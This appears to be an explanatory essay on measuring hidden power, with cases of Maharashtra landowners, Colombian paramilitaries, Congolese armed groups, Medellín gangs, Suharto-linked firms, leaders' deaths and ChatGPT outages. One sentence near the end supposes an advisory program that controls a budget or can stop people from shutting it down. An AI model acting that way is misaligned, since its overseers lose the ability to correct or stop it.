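Marathas have long been the state's dominant caste and are its largest, with about 38% of the surveyed households. They own more land than any other caste in 59% of the villages. In the others, the main landowners usually belong to the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes that rank above the Scheduled Castes, or Dalits.

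There is a historical reason to treat this difference as given. Maratha families built up their landholdings over centuries, partly through service to the region's rulers. Farmland seldom changes hands, so the main landowning caste in a village today is usually the one that owned the land long before elected councils had programmes to run. Anderson, Francois and colleagues (2015), in *One Kind of Democracy*, report that the two groups of villages have similar geography, climate and soil.

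| Outcome | Villages where Marathas own the most land, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Employment scheme operating | Lower by "about 8%" |
| Daily farm wage | 8% to 10% lower |
| Days that labourers worked | No significant difference |
| Monsoon-season crop yield | Over 7,000 rupees per acre higher |
| Households that gave cash or labour to village projects in the past year | 18 percentage points more |

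Farm profits were also significantly higher in the Maratha-land villages. The first row is a less firm result than the wage gap because its 8% is ambiguous. If it means percentage points, the scheme operated in roughly 17% of Maratha-land villages and 25% of the others, which is a large gap. If it means 8% of the average rate, the gap is under two points and hardly matters.

Landowners have a reason to keep the scheme out. A labourer who can get the minimum wage on a public works project will refuse farm work that pays less, and may not be available at harvest time. A farmer and activist told the researchers about a belt of villages along the Godavari river where Maratha farmers had stopped the government from building roads because the work would have drawn away their labourers. The government eventually built the roads with workers from elsewhere. This is one activist's account, so it illustrates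 the motive but doesn't show how common such opposition is.

### Votes in return for insurance

A study of elections alone would have rated these villages as working democracies. Anderson and colleagues found freely contested elections, fair vote counts, high turnout and no coercion of voters. In the working paper *One Kind of Democracy*, Anderson, Francois and Kotwal add that voters believed their representatives strongly reflected their will.

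A survey of trust would have rated the Maratha-land villages higher still. Residents were more likely to say that people in the village could be trusted, and less likely to expect large landowners to cheat them. Anderson and colleagues think this goodwill comes from the same relationships that keep the landowners in control. Maratha landowners help poor households, who have little other protection against a failed crop or a hospital bill. The landowners lend or give money for weddings and illnesses, and use their contacts in trading networks, credit cooperatives and government offices to get a labourer a loan or a hospital bed. In return, the labourer's household votes for them or their allies.

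Suppose, with invented numbers, that a labourer earns 10,000 rupees a year on farms, and that the employment scheme would raise farm wages by 9%, or 900 rupees. A landowner promises 3,000 rupees of help in a bad year, and one year in five is bad, so the promise costs 600 rupees a year on average. The landowner saves 300 rupees a year, while the labourer gives up 900 rupees for help worth 600. The labourer may still accept, because 3,000 rupees matters far more when a child is ill than 900 does in an ordinary year.

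Each labourer has an even stronger reason to vote with the landowner, because one vote almost never decides who wins the council. A labourer who votes against the landowner loses the insurance, and still gets the low wage unless enough others do the same. A minority can therefore win a free election against the interests of the majority.

The landowner also needs some idea of how people voted. A village has about 400 households, divided into five or six wards for council elections, so each ward has only 70 or 80. Even with a secret ballot, a landowner who knows every household can make a good guess.

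This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's model of captured democracy, which Anderson and colleagues cite. The elite's spending consists of loans and favours, which do not appear in any record of campaign finance or council business.

Data from another state support one link in this account. *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?* (Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) found that voters in rural West Bengal rewarded politicians for welfare benefits that can be withheld from a particular household, but not for local public goods, although they reported benefiting from both. That is what we would expect if people trade their votes for favours they could lose.

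### When a lottery reserves the head's seat

Holding office and owning land usually go together in these villages, so it is hard to tell which one determines policy. Marathas filled 63% of the village head posts open to all castes, and most Maratha heads owned more than five acres, according to *Distress in Marathaland* (Anderson, Francois and colleagues, 2016).

A lottery partly separates Maratha land dominance from control of the village head's post. At each election, the state's electoral commission uses random number tables to reserve some of these posts for lower castes and tribes. The Other Backward Classes get 27%, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (India's indigenous peoples) get shares in proportion to their numbers in the state. Marathas can't stand for reserved posts. Anderson and colleagues estimate that Maratha land dominance raises the chance of a Maratha head by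 40 percentage points in villages where the post is unreserved, and by 22 points across all villages.

Landowners must affect wages mostly by some route other than putting a Maratha in the head's post. If that were the only route, that 22-point difference would have to produce the whole gap in wages, and a Maratha head would have to lower wages by between 8/0.22 and 10/0.22, or roughly 36% to 45%, which isn't credible. Landowners may influence heads from other castes, or they may hold wages down as employers, without the council's help.

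There is some evidence that powerful groups influence village heads from other castes. Anderson and colleagues report that these groups have used proxies, candidates from an eligible caste who serve them once elected. The researchers therefore treat the head's caste as an imperfect sign of who has power.

Husbands are similarly suspected of governing through wives who hold seats reserved for women. Seminar's *Are husbands the problem?* reports that in over 360 Maharashtra villages studied since 2020, 66% of female heads said they made more of the council's decisions than anyone else in their household, compared with 87% of male heads. Some women may have been embarrassed to admit that a husband was in charge. Even so, these self-reports suggest that many women in reserved seats do govern, and that researchers have to show case by case that a woman is a proxy.

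The office itself also matters. Lower-caste villagers reported better public services in their neighbourhoods, and thought the head was more honest, when the head came from their own caste. Ordinary Marathas reported no gain from having a Maratha head. This suggests that the larger landowners hold power, not the caste as a whole, since many Marathas are poor and 13% own no land.

Using the lottery, Anderson and Francois found that villages with reserved seats had more anti-poverty programmes and were better governed on other measures, but only when the head's caste was medium-sized. They attribute this to a "politics of fear", in which a caste that might lose the seat to a rival keeps a lazy or corrupt leader because replacing him could let the other side in. If the seat is reserved for that caste, its members can replace him safely. A very small caste has no hope of winning an open seat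 and a very large one has no fear of losing it, so reservation changes little for either. The published version, *Reservations and the politics of fear* (Anderson and Francois, 2023), keeps this explanation.

The lottery changes only who may stand for office, yet it changed a good deal in some villages, so policy depends partly on who holds office and landowners do not decide everything. Small castes saw no improvement, which is consistent with both the politics of fear and control by landowners. A majority of Scheduled Caste households own no land and work as labourers, and a village head from such a household may be unable to defy an employer.

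The comparison is also less random than the lottery, because Anderson and Francois compare reserved heads with heads from similar-sized castes who won open seats, and open seats are not won at random. A middling caste that beats the Marathas may have had a landowner's backing. Reservation could then improve government by producing heads who owe the landowners less, even if fear of rival castes played no part.

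### Other differences between the villages

Landowners were not randomly distributed across villages. Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik (2026), in *Land Inequality in India*, find that colonial institutions had lasting effects on who owns land in India, and that holdings become more concentrated where land is more valuable. If the strongest caste took the best land centuries ago, Maratha villages could differ from the others for reasons unrelated to politics.

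Water is the most likely of these. Maratha smallholders had irrigation on 33% of their land, compared with 23% for those from the Other Backward Classes, and Anderson and colleagues found that irrigation was strongly associated with yields even among Marathas. Some of the extra 7,000 rupees per acre may come from wells, although political connections may also make it easier for a family to get the credit and electricity for a well.

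In the Maratha-land villages, yields are higher but wages are lower. Fertile soil or irrigation doesn't explain the low wages, because farmers with larger harvests usually want more workers and have to pay them more. Low wages also count against the idea that these villages lack the employment scheme because their labourers don't need it. This combination of results is the best evidence that the landowners themselves make a difference.

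Anderson and colleagues tested other ways landowners might win elections. If Maratha landowners won because they were more capable representatives, their villages should have better public services or more money from the state, but they have neither. If the landowners won by setting the poor against each other, trust should be lower in their villages, but it is higher.

The share of Marathas in the population is harder to deal with because it is correlated with who owns the land. Castes from the Other Backward Classes own most of the land only in villages where Marathas are a minority. The researchers control for the number of Marathas, but there are few villages where Marathas are numerous and another group owns most of the land. The control therefore depends heavily on the assumed form of the relationship between the number of Marathas and outcomes.

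The study compares Maratha landowners with landowners from other castes, much as the Indian close-election studies compare heirs with outsiders, and Marathas have advantages besides land. Between 1962 and 2004 they held 55% of the seats in the state legislature, and they headed 86 of the state's 105 sugar factories. A landowner from another caste with the same acreage would have fewer contacts to offer a labourer in trouble. The study is good evidence that a locally dominant group can sway an elected council, but even with a perfect control it couldn't show how much of that power comes from land and how much from status or connections.

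Researchers can also look for patrons directly. *Patronage and power in rural India* (Bhattacharya, Kar and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of 36 villages from 2013 and 2014 to map which households depend on which others, and identified centres of power from the resulting networks. This method doesn't assume that landowners are in charge.

*Local institutional structure and clientelistic access to employment* (Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi, 2017), an earlier paper in the same research programme, found that a patron's clients had better access to work under the national employment scheme, which has since replaced Maharashtra's own. The Maharashtra landowners seem instead to keep such work out. Both are plausible uses of power, because a patron who can't block a programme can still choose who benefits from it. A researcher who took a missing jobs scheme as the sign of a powerful landowner would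 overlook the patrons who hand out the jobs.

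## Armed groups that tax and deliver votes in Colombia and eastern Congo

Armed groups can sway elections by threatening voters, whereas the landowners of Maharashtra sway village councils with favours. Armed groups can also collect taxes without holding any office. Researchers have used votes and taxes as separate signs of where these groups rule.

### Colombia's paramilitaries enter politics

Colombia's right-wing paramilitaries spread in the 1980s, when drug traffickers who had bought ranches joined established landowners in organising armed protection against left-wing guerrillas. In 1997 most of these forces united in a national federation, the AUC. AUC commanders met politicians in Santa Fé de Ralito in 2001 and signed a secret document with them calling for the "refounding of the country". New parties, often with links to the paramilitaries, ran in the 2002 national elections.

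Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013), in *The Monopoly of Violence*, tested whether elections changed more after 2001 where paramilitaries were strong. They measured strength by the number of paramilitary attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in each municipality from 1997 to 2001. They counted about twenty kinds of incident from newspapers and police reports, including murders, kidnappings, threats and illegal checkpoints. They classed the quarter of municipalities with the highest attack rates as high-presence areas.

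The table shows the average share of the Senate vote that went to third parties, meaning parties other than the Liberals, the Conservatives and the left.

| | Before 2001 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| High-presence municipalities | 21.4% | 52.7% |
| Other municipalities | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Third parties gained everywhere, but they gained about 12 points more in areas with high paramilitary presence. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the effect at about 16 points relative to the 1991 election. That estimate is probably too high, because a gap of 5 or 6 points had already opened by 1994 and 1998, before the paramilitaries entered politics. With controls for poverty, land inequality, drug crops and earlier left-wing and right-wing voting, the gap is 2.5 points in 1998, 11.7 in 2002 and 8.0 in 2006. The gap therefore grew by about 9 points between 1998 and 2002, which is still large for parties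 that used to win a quarter of the vote.

Votes also became more concentrated in high-presence areas, where the most popular list of candidates took a significantly larger share in 2002 and 2006. We would expect this if gunmen were telling people how to vote, though a well-liked local politician can also win by a landslide.

Testimony supports the view that armed groups used coercion to deliver votes. In San Onofre, a town near the Caribbean coast, a resident described how a commander put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two and threatened to kill them if his candidate lost. Elsewhere paramilitaries collected people's identity cards and voted in their place, or frightened voters into staying at home and then stuffed the ballot boxes.

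Guerrilla attacks, by contrast, had no consistent effect on the vote. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the main guerrilla group, the FARC, wanted to overthrow the government, so no governing party could safely bargain with it. The paramilitaries mostly wanted control of their own regions.

Voters in these areas may also have come to like the paramilitaries' candidates. Controlling for earlier voting makes this less likely but can't rule it out, and Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about calling their estimates causal.

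### Arrests and roll-call votes

If the paramilitaries had got senators elected, those senators should have had ties to them. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much of each Senate list's vote came from municipalities with a high paramilitary presence. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the list's senator was about 14 points more likely to be under arrest later for paramilitary links, or 10 points after allowing for party and for the politics of the areas that voted for the list.

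The Supreme Court, which led the investigations, was largely independent of politicians. But investigators may have looked hardest at areas they already suspected, and arrests do not always lead to convictions. Of the 20 senators who relied most on high-presence areas, seven had been arrested by May 2009, and courts had found two of them guilty and two not guilty.

Roll-call records show how each senator voted on an issue where the paramilitaries' interest was plain. The Justice and Peace Law of 2005 set the terms for paramilitaries who laid down their weapons. Committees in both houses had rejected two lenient articles, but the full Senate voted to restore them. One cut the sentences of certain former paramilitaries by 10%, and the other classed their crimes as sedition, a political offence, which would have protected them from extradition to the United States.

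A list whose share of votes from high-presence areas was 10 percentage points higher was 8 to 13 points more likely to support the two articles. With party held constant, the estimate is 9 points and no longer significant at the 5% level, partly because the data cover only 57 lists. The paramilitaries may have influenced the votes through parties, since they promoted some of the new ones. But Conservative senators backed the articles at least as often as third-party senators did, and they were allies of President Álvaro Uribe, whose draft had contained the articles. Some senators may have voted out of party loyalty, or because they thought peace required lenient terms.

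There is firmer evidence in the Senate's vote to let a president serve a second consecutive term, which would allow Uribe to run again. A list that drew 10 percentage points more of its vote from areas with high paramilitary presence was about 16 points more likely to vote yes, even with party held constant. Senators who relied on paramilitary areas therefore tended to support a president whose policies the paramilitaries preferred, but this doesn't show that anyone had struck a deal. Acemoglu and colleagues report no direct evidence of a formal coalition between Uribe and the paramilitaries and say they don't believe there was one. Uribe later extradited 14 paramilitary leaders.

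Roll calls are also limited as evidence of capture because Colombia's Congress didn't record individual votes on most questions. Researchers can study only the few it did record.

### Where the paramilitaries stayed

A government may leave an armed group alone because the group brings it votes. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, the governing party drives paramilitaries out of a region only if

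$$b + c\,(\theta - m)\,\frac{R}{N} > 0.$$

Here $b$ is the net benefit of regaining control, $R$ is what holding office is worth to the party, $N$ is the number of regions, and $c$ is how strongly votes affect the party's chance of winning. The party's vote share would be $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta$ in a free election and is $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ under paramilitary control.

Suppose there are 100 regions, $R$ is 1,000, $c$ is 2 and $b$ is 4. In one region the party would win 30% of a free vote but gets 60% under the paramilitaries. The party would lose 2 × 0.3 × 1,000/100, or 6, by driving them out. That is more than the benefit of 4, so the government leaves them in place. In another region the party gets 60% with or without them. It would lose no votes by removing the paramilitaries, so the government removes them. So a government can be strong enough to disarm a group and still choose not to.

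In the model, paramilitaries should last longest where Uribe did well in 2002 but the previous conservative president, Andrés Pastrana, did badly in 1998. Acemoglu and colleagues found this pattern across 319 municipalities that had paramilitary attacks before the 2002 election. Where Pastrana's share was 20 points below average, a 10-point higher share for Uribe was associated with about 0.03 more attacks per 1,000 people in 2003 to 2005, compared with an average of 0.21 in places with paramilitaries. Where Pastrana's share was 20 points above average, Uribe's share made almost no difference.

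As a check, they ran the same test on the period before the paramilitaries entered national politics. The combined pattern disappeared, as it should have, but the simple link between Uribe's vote and later attacks was about as large as in the main test. That link alone is therefore not evidence of a bargain, and the evidence rests on the combination of a high Uribe vote and a low Pastrana vote. With the full set of controls, the statistical significance of that combination varies between versions of the test.

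Counting attacks can also miss control, because a group that everyone in town obeys may have no need to attack anybody. Attacks in high-presence areas fell by about 60% between 2000–01 and 2004–05, while the AUC was formally disbanding. Critics disputed whether its groups had given up control or had only made it look legitimate, and attack counts can't settle that. Researchers got similar results using the number of people armed groups had displaced, but this also measures violence more than rule.

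Tax collection is a more direct sign of who governs. Salvatore Mancuso, an AUC commander, said that in the areas the group controlled, "we were the ones collecting taxes, we delivered justice". In Congo, a researcher measured who collected taxes.

### Why coltan is easier to tax than gold

In the 1990s, the central government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of large areas in the east, and dozens of armed groups moved in. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, used changes in mineral prices to find out when such groups start to govern. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson. He distinguished roving bandits, who steal what they can and leave, from stationary bandits, who hold a place, protect it from other thieves and take a regular share.

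At the start of 2000, Sony announced that its PlayStation 2 would go on sale for Christmas. The console needed coltan, a mineral found in eastern Congo, and coltan's price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Armed groups in Congo did not cause this change or the sharp rise in gold prices after 2006, which came as investors looked for a safe place for their money.

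Coltan is bulky. A miner may dig 20 kilograms in a day, and porters carry it out of the mine in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so armed men at a roadblock can see every bag and demand a share. A gold miner produces 0.1 to 10 grams a day and can hide it in clothing or swallow it, so a group that wants money from gold has to charge miners for permission to work or tax them where they spend their earnings.

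No government had recorded any of this, so Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to 239 villages to collect histories of the villages and 411 mining sites, going back to 1995. The surveyors spent a week in each village. They interviewed six to eight households in private, trained local people who knew the area's past well to compile their own account, and compared the versions in a day-long meeting.

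The analysis compares how places with and without each mineral changed as its price changed, much like a difference-in-differences design. The table gives the estimates as approximate percentage-point changes when the price doubles, with standard errors in brackets.

| What happened in a given year | Coltan price doubles, coltan areas | Gold price doubles, gold areas |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked the area | +14 (4) | −4 (4) |
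| An armed group taxed output leaving the mine | +4 (1) | −3 (1) |
| An armed group charged miners an entry fee | +1 (1) | +3 (2) |
| One group controlled the mine | +5 (2) | +3 (3) |
| An armed group provided security at the mine | +4 (1) | +3 (3) |
| One group controlled the miners' village | +3 (2) | +8 (3) |
| An armed group provided security in the village | +1 (1) | +10 (3) |

Armed groups moved to places where they could collect taxes. When coltan became valuable, they set up at the mines, especially those near airstrips, from which traders flew the mineral out. When gold became valuable, they took over the villages instead, where they added market taxes and officials to collect them.

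The main weakness is that the data rely on memory, and some villagers were describing events from about 20 years earlier. But random errors in dates would weaken the pattern, and people in coltan and gold areas have no obvious reason to misremember in just the ways the theory predicts. Local fighting could also have affected the coltan price, since Congo produced about 12% of world supply in 2000. Sánchez de la Sierra gets the same results for coltan using only 1999 to 2001, when demand for the console explains the price.

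### Why taxes reveal more about rule than theft

A few armed men can rob a village once, but to collect a tax every week, a group has to stay, keep other groups away and know who owes what. One militia, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It held censuses, issued mining permits, ran courts and charged businesses a 10% sales tax, a rate it set to compete with the official one.

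A group's choice between taxing and looting also depends on how long it expects to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looting a village brings in 100 the first season and 10 in each later one, because people stop producing things to steal. Taxing and protecting it brings in 30 every season. After four seasons, looting has brought in 130 in total and taxing 120. After five, the totals are 140 and 150, so a group that expects to hold the village for at least five seasons does better by taxing.

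In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found that by 2009 bandits were taxing, administering and protecting some remote Congolese villages. They also found that after an international military operation made regular taxation permanently impossible, the same bandits turned to violent robbery. A researcher who measured power by counting attacks would have concluded that these groups were becoming more powerful just as they lost the ability to govern. In the later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues conclude that a state can push rebels into plundering citizens by stopping them from taxing.

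Taxation can show which group rules a village, but not on whose behalf it rules or whether villagers consent. Men from the Congolese army were in charge in 26% of the 615 periods in which one armed group held a village, and they mostly collected illegal taxes for their own benefit. A researcher who counted soldiers as a sign of state control would have been wrong about these villages. Regional militias taxed output leaving the mine in 66% of the years they were in charge, compared with 22% for militias that villagers had formed themselves, but households considered the regional militias legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 75% for the village militias.

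### Two rulers in Medellín

More than 350 gangs operate in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, even though the state is far stronger there than in eastern Congo. They make their money mainly from selling drugs, but most also settle disputes, punish thieves and collect a weekly security fee, typically about $1 from a household and $2 from a business. Residents call the fee a *vacuna*, or vaccine.

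For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019 about how often the state and the local gang responded to 17 kinds of problem, such as a mugging or an unpaid debt. The state averaged 0.41 and the gangs 0.34 on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). In 31% of the neighbourhoods, people said the gang responded more often than the state.

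To find out whether more government means less gang rule, Blattman and colleagues used a change to the city's internal borders. In 1987 the council divided six large districts into 16 smaller ones, each with its own police station and offices for resolving disputes. Some blocks ended up much farther from their assigned officials than blocks just across a new border. Over the following decades, the city more than doubled its police per resident and increased security spending almost twentyfold, so the blocks that stayed close to their officials were also closer to the added police and spending.

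Thirty years later, residents of blocks 400 metres closer to these offices than their neighbours across the border found the state about 12% more accessible and reported about 23% more gang rule. The researchers had expected that gangs might retreat as the state advanced, but found no sign of it. An earlier version of the study by Blattman and colleagues also reported an experiment in which the city intensified its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, and gang rule did not decrease there either.

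Gang leaders explained that they keep order partly to keep the police away. A quiet street gives officers little reason to visit, which protects drug sales. Blattman and colleagues express the gang's response to more state governing as

$$\frac{\partial q_g}{\partial q_s} = \frac{\lambda\pi - \gamma}{2\beta - \delta\pi},$$

where $q_g$ and $q_s$ are the amounts of governing by gang and state. The term $\gamma$ measures how easily residents can replace the gang's services with the state's, and $\pi$ is the illegal income the gang could earn on the block. When the state is closer, extra governing protects more of that income, and $\lambda$ measures how much more. The denominator, normally positive, reflects how fast the returns to governing shrink as the gang does more of it.

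Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the denominator is 2. On a block with no drug income, each extra unit of state governing reduces the gang's by 0.2, because residents need the gang less. If $\lambda\pi$ is 1, each extra unit raises the gang's governing by 0.3. The data fit this, since gangs responded to the state mainly in neighbourhoods near profitable drug markets and apparently not at all elsewhere.

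The evidence is weaker for the leaders' claim that governing earns them residents' loyalty. As the gang and the state both governed more in the areas with the most drug potential, residents came to see both as less legitimate.

No block-level record of gangs exists from before 1987, so the researchers have to assume that the council didn't draw its borders around gang territories. They also excluded borders along rivers and ridges, which might have separated gangs anyway. Blocks on either side were alike in 15 of 17 measured characteristics. Residents noticed only a modest improvement in state services, so it's hard to infer from the study what a much larger increase would do. Blattman and colleagues think that a very large one could still displace the gangs.

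In Medellín, the state and a gang can both govern the same street, and both can expand their role at the same time. Colombia's paramilitaries and the politicians they favoured could also both gain from their relationship. These cases differ from the model of landowners and citizens described at the start, in which only one side controls the rules in any period. A researcher therefore has to measure each party's power separately, because evidence that one has grown stronger doesn't show that the other has grown weaker.

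### Power without soldiers or taxes

Ranking gangs by the fees they collect can understate the power of those that charge little. In Medellín, 85% of respondents said that the gang charged security fees in their neighbourhood, but only about a tenth of residents and a quarter of businesses said they paid. Some gang leaders said they kept fees low because they valued order more than the money.

Some power needs neither force nor revenue. Sánchez de la Sierra cites the archaeologists Kent Flannery and Joyce Marcus, who traced chiefs' authority to supernatural energy, expertise and toughness. Data on taxes and attacks mainly reflect toughness. Armed groups in Congo evidently took the other two seriously. In 17% of the periods when they held a village, they hunted down spiritual leaders who opposed them, and in 45% they ruled through the local chief instead of replacing him.

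Information can also give people power that neither measure captures. A former head of information services at Colombia's presidential intelligence agency told prosecutors he had written a program that used confidential voter lists so that fake ballots could be cast for people who hadn't voted. Nobody had to threaten those voters, so the fraud would not have appeared in any count of attacks.

An adviser whose recommendations a minister always follows is even harder to detect, because the adviser collects no taxes, commands no one, and may break no law. A program that advises officials would be just as hard to detect, unless it came to control a budget or could stop people from shutting it down. To detect this influence, researchers need to observe what the minister does when the advice stops.

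## What changes when a ruler falls ill or a chatbot goes offline

Researchers can't remove a minister's closest adviser for a week to see what changes, but illness, accidents and technical faults sometimes remove people or systems without warning. If outcomes change when someone is suddenly absent, they depended on that person. Researchers have applied this reasoning to a dictator, to heads of government and to a chatbot. The absence must be unexpected, and its cause must be unrelated to the outcome. When a president resigns during a recession, for example, growth may pick up afterwards just because the recession ended.

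### Suharto's health and share prices in Jakarta

Rumours that Suharto was ill occasionally unsettled the Indonesian stock market in the mid-1990s. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, searched news archives and identified six such episodes between January 1995 and April 1997. He measured each firm's reliance on Suharto with ratings from the Castle Group, a Jakarta consultancy, which had scored the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 on how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies belonging to Suharto's children got a 5. The ratings covered 79 listed firms, and Fisman shifted the scale to run from 0 to 4.

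He studied share prices because profits can hide the value of connections. A firm that receives an import monopoly may spend most of the proceeds on staying in favour.

Firms with higher ratings lost more in all six episodes. On average, each step up the scale went with an extra loss of 0.6 percentage points, so the most dependent firms lost about 2.4 points more than the least dependent. The gap was wider when the rumour was more serious, which Fisman judged by how far the whole Jakarta market moved, after subtracting movements it shared with other Asian markets. His estimate is

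$$R = 0.06 - 0.19\,D - 0.32\,M + 0.28\,(M \times D),$$

where $R$ is a firm's return in per cent, $D$ its rating and $M$ the market's return. Only the last coefficient is statistically significant. It means that for every 1% the market fell, each step up the scale cost a firm another 0.28 points.

Suharto stayed in office throughout, so these losses reflect only a higher chance of losing him. To estimate the full value of connections, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly. The most common answer was 20%. With $M = -20$, each step lowers a firm's return by 0.19 + 5.6, or about 5.8 points, and the most dependent firms lose 23 points more than the least dependent. Fisman warns that this calculation goes far beyond his data. In the worst of the six episodes, each step lowered returns by 0.95 points, which corresponds in the formula to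 a market fall of less than 3%.

Connected firms' shares might react more to bad news of any kind, so Fisman checked the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997 and the days after the main US share index fell by more than 2%. On those days a firm's rating made no difference to its return.

He couldn't use Suharto's actual fall in May 1998. Investors had expected it for months, few shares were trading, and riots and a currency collapse were moving prices at the same time. It also wasn't clear that the regime had ended, since a longtime ally took over and left Suharto's mayors in place.

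Share prices reflect what investors believe, and in *Corruption Lecture 4* Olken asks whether prices add anything to simply asking people. They probably do, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Firms owned by Suharto's relatives lost market share after his fall, which partly supports what these investors believed.

Unlike a simple test of absence, Fisman's design used ratings that were in place before most of the rumours, so he could check whether the losses fell on the firms that Suharto was supposed to favour. But he couldn't tell whether Suharto personally chose who got what. The same shares would have fallen if aides had handed out licences in Suharto's name and expected to lose their posts along with him.

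### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether a national leader's death changes economic growth. They excluded assassinations, which may result from economic trouble, and kept 57 leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. For each leader, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

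In Mozambique, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. In other countries, growth slowed or hardly changed after a leader died. Across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero, as we would expect if good and bad leaders are equally likely to die in office. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth rose or fell more than usual.

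Growth in these countries typically varies by about 6 points from one year to the next. Two five-year averages will then differ by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 6^2/5}$, or about 3.8 points. Around leaders' deaths, the variance of the difference was 31% higher. If the extra variance comes from replacing one leader with another, each leader accounts for half of it, and the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

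$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{(J-1)\,\sigma^2}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.312 \times 36}{5}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points of growth a year},$$

where $J$ is the ratio of actual to expected variance, $\sigma$ the yearly variation and $T$ the number of years in each average. For autocrats $J$ is 1.62 and the effect is 2.1 points. For leaders of democracies, Jones and Olken found no detectable effect.

Jones and Olken attribute this to the limits on a leader's power. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries with no political parties or no legislature. Autocrats' deaths also led to unusual changes in inflation, but democrats' deaths did not. As a check, they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier and found nothing unusual at those dates.

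The finding for democracies is weaker than the one for autocracies. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the test could have missed a real effect. It could also miss one if successors resemble the leaders they replace. If the quality of successive leaders had a correlation of 0.8, the extra variance would be only a fifth as large as with no correlation. A vice-president from the same party may continue the same policies, so the leader's death may change little even if those policies matter a great deal. Easterly and Pennings also dispute the contrast. They estimated the effects of individual leaders on growth and found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to show a significant effect than those in democracies.

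### ChatGPT outages during trading hours

Chatbot outages are more frequent than rulers' deaths and have exact start and end times. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours. Two articles from the researchers' university, Singapore Management University, give different sizes for the drop. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports about 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports about 6%.

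The ChatGPT outages occurred on different days and at different times of day, so the market's normal daily rhythm is unlikely to explain the drop in trading. The researchers also searched the news to check that no other service had failed at the same time. Trading dropped about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that people used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for firms that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more institutional shareholders that trade in and out quickly.

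Individual trades also moved prices less during outages. Cheng and colleagues read this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, because an informed trade should shift the price as other traders learn from it. They also found that, over the longer run, AI-assisted trading made share prices reflect more information about firms.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on retail investors, who are individuals trading for themselves. For each share, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, controlling for recent returns, firm size, volatility and analyst coverage.

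| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| How far a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices actually paid | −4.4% |
| Volatility | −9.0% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

He still finds the fall in retail trading when she leaves out days with company news or major economic announcements, and she finds no fall when she pretends that each outage happened a day earlier. She traced the causes of 11 outages, which included software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none had any plausible connection to the stock market. The sample has 1.6 million observations, but they come from only 21 events, and most of the main estimates are statistically significant by a modest margin.

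She calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer". When ChatGPT was working, the strongest common pattern in each industry explained 20.8% of the movement in share prices, compared with 14.1% during outages. Heavy selling by retail investors usually pushed a share price down for a few minutes, and the price recovered within days, which suggests an overreaction. This pattern weakened during outages.

Cheng and colleagues found the same fall in price impact as He but explained it differently. In He's account, investors without ChatGPT went back to buying what others were selling, which steadied prices. Both explanations could be right for different investors. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which chatbots add information to trading but also make traders' errors more alike, so the benefit rises with adoption and then declines. In the paper's data,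 the gains peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, after Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, OpenAI blocked the service for users in Italy. It restored access on 28 April. The block surprised almost everyone and was unrelated to how well Italian firms were doing.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Over the month ChatGPT was offline in Italy, the more exposed firms lost about 9% of their value relative to the others. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

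This is early evidence, from a working paper written within months of the ban, and the 9% fall is hard to interpret as the value of using ChatGPT for four weeks. If investors had been reacting to a month of lost work, share prices of exposed firms should have recovered at least partly once the service returned, but they did not noticeably rebound in the next two months. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in the long-run prospects of such firms in Italy, in which case much of the fall reflects investors' fear of regulators.

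Italy's ban on ChatGPT also widened the gap between buying and selling prices of Italian shares, whereas the gap narrowed during ChatGPT outages in the United States. The effects may differ because the ban lasted a month rather than two hours, and because Italian shares may have fewer traders to replace those who drop out. Evidence from the ban also doesn't clearly support He's view that ChatGPT makes investors behave alike. According to He, Even-Tov and colleagues found that during the ban, the shares within investors' portfolios moved together more closely and the portfolios became more volatile.

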